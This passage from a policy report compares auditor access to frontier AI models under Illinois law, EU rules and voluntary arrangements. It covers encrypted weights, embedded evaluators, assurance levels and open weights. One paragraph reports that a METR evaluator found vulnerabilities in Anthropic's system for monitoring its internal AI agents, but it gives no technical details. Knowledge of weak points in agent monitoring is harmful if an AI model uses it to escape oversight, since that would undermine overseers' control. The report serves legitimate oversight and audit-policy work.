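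The developer may also impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to work on its premises or restricting note-taking and the copying, keeping or removal of material. An auditor in Illinois therefore has no right to a decrypted copy. The Illinois Act limits these restrictions only through the auditor's right to necessary materials, whereas European rules forbid constraints that materially impede an evaluation.

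An auditor could still learn a lot about how a developer manages its keys. Each framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by staff or outsiders. An auditor could check this description without decrypting the model, by reading the key-release policy, looking for old programs on the approved list and comparing the server's log with the staff rota.

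Giving a model to an auditor doesn't count as deploying it under the Act, so the developer doesn't have to publish a new transparency report first. A leak through the auditor might also go unreported. The Act requires a report within 72 hours when someone copies the weights without permission, but only if death or bodily injury results. A European signatory would have to report the same theft within days even if nobody was hurt.

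Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the civil penalty under Illinois's law at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and a developer might rather pay that than show an auditor something damaging. The published audit report may put more pressure on the developer, because the auditor must describe material deviations from the law and the developer must release a redacted copy within 30 days.

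| | Commission evaluation | Code of Practice | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding | Voluntary | Binding |
| Timing | When the AI Office decides | As part of the developer's risk assessment | Every year from 2028 |
| Who chooses the auditor | Commission | Developer | Developer |
| Access to internals | Yes, on request, including weights | Yes, where "adequate access" calls for it | Not specified |
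| Restrictions by the developer | Must not materially impede the evaluation | Security and confidentiality protocols | On-site review, limits on notes and copying |

### What developers have allowed voluntarily

Most outside evaluators have received much less access than European law could require. They typically test a version of the model through an API, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, although some have received versions with fewer safeguards or models the developer uses only internally.

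In the enclave pilots described earlier, the UK and Singapore institutes also worked without access to the internals of a leading model.

Anthropic and OpenAI both let evaluators into their offices in 2026. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research also spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

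In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators access similar to employees'. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Embedding an evaluator with the developer avoids much of the conflict over keys. The evaluator uses the model on the developer's machines, where it is already decrypted, so nobody new receives the key and no extra copy is made. However, the developer keeps complete control and can end all of the evaluator's access at once by withdrawing permission.

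The main security risk of working on site is that evaluators see and hear things unrelated to their task. They might come across training data, which RUSI's taskforce considered a high risk to share. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests supervising evaluators, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before they join a competitor. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

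The paper also proposes terms that would make it harder for a developer to restrict access quietly. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any other request. The evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive details from the report but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would say whether any removal affected their conclusions.

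Amodei and Altman have committed to the principle but not to these specific terms. Letting a single evaluator into the building for one week would also satisfy what they said. Both visits concerned how a company monitors and contains its AI agents. Training probes or fine-tuning a model would require much broader permission than METR needed in March.

### How much access does a given level of assurance need?

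Readers can rely more on an auditor's conclusion when it depends less on what the developer says. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to describe this reliability, while Charnock's three access levels describe what an auditor can do with a model.

The lowest level, AAL-1, corresponds to current best practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of frontier models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for both technical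 and organisational reasons.

Access should grow with the level and scope of the audit. It may cover a model's internals, how the developer trained it, how the company divides its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The paper suggests showing the most sensitive items on site to only some members of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise them.

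The levels also help decide who needs the key. At AAL-1, the developer can run the authorisation server without much harm to the result, because the auditor already trusts the developer on many other points. An auditor who wants to rule out deception can't let the developer alone choose the file, the release policy and the moment of decryption. That auditor needs an independent check that the decrypted weights match those in production, and a way to get access that the developer can't quietly refuse.

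Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms for listed companies in the United States. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also accredit custodians, which would partly solve the problem of the custodian with $10 million, since a firm that can't pay for a leaked model could still lose its business.

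### Would it be better to publish the weights?

Under all of these arrangements, a few approved people examine a model and everyone else has to trust their findings. In Illinois, the developer chooses those people. If a developer publishes its weights instead, anyone can examine the model without needing someone to release a key. A student in another country could probe the activations, repeat an auditor's experiment and point out any errors.

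Open weights have already helped auditors, as in Pour Demain's enclave test with GLM-5.1. Outside researchers use open models to develop many of the tools for white-box audits, and without those models they might have no such tools to use on closed ones.

A published model is equally open to people who want to misuse it. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) accepts that open models have unique benefits for research and customisation, but says that they are implicated in many misuse incidents, that their safeguards are relatively easy to remove, and that their release is irreversible. If an auditor finds before release that an encrypted model can help to make a weapon, the developer can still fix it. Once an open model is published, the developer can warn people about such a finding but can't withdraw the copies.

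This reply is strongest for the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues put open models 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, depending on the ability. Encrypting a model that is no more dangerous than one already available for download protects the developer's investment but adds little to public safety. For a leading model, secrecy may delay the spread of a dangerous ability by less than a year. That delay is still valuable if defenders use it, for example to fix the software flaws that the model can find.

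Publication doesn't guarantee an inspection either, because nobody has to examine an open model. An auditor under contract must examine the model and report on it. Open weights also don't show what a company does with its model on its own servers, such as which filters it runs or how it monitors its AI agents.

The complaint about the small circle of approved auditors is fair. The remedy is to approve more of them, which adds little risk if they all work through a restricted interface. Bengio and colleagues also call for secure access for independent third parties. A regulator could bar the developer from choosing all of a model's auditors, and require every auditor to publish its methods so that researchers without access could test them on open models.
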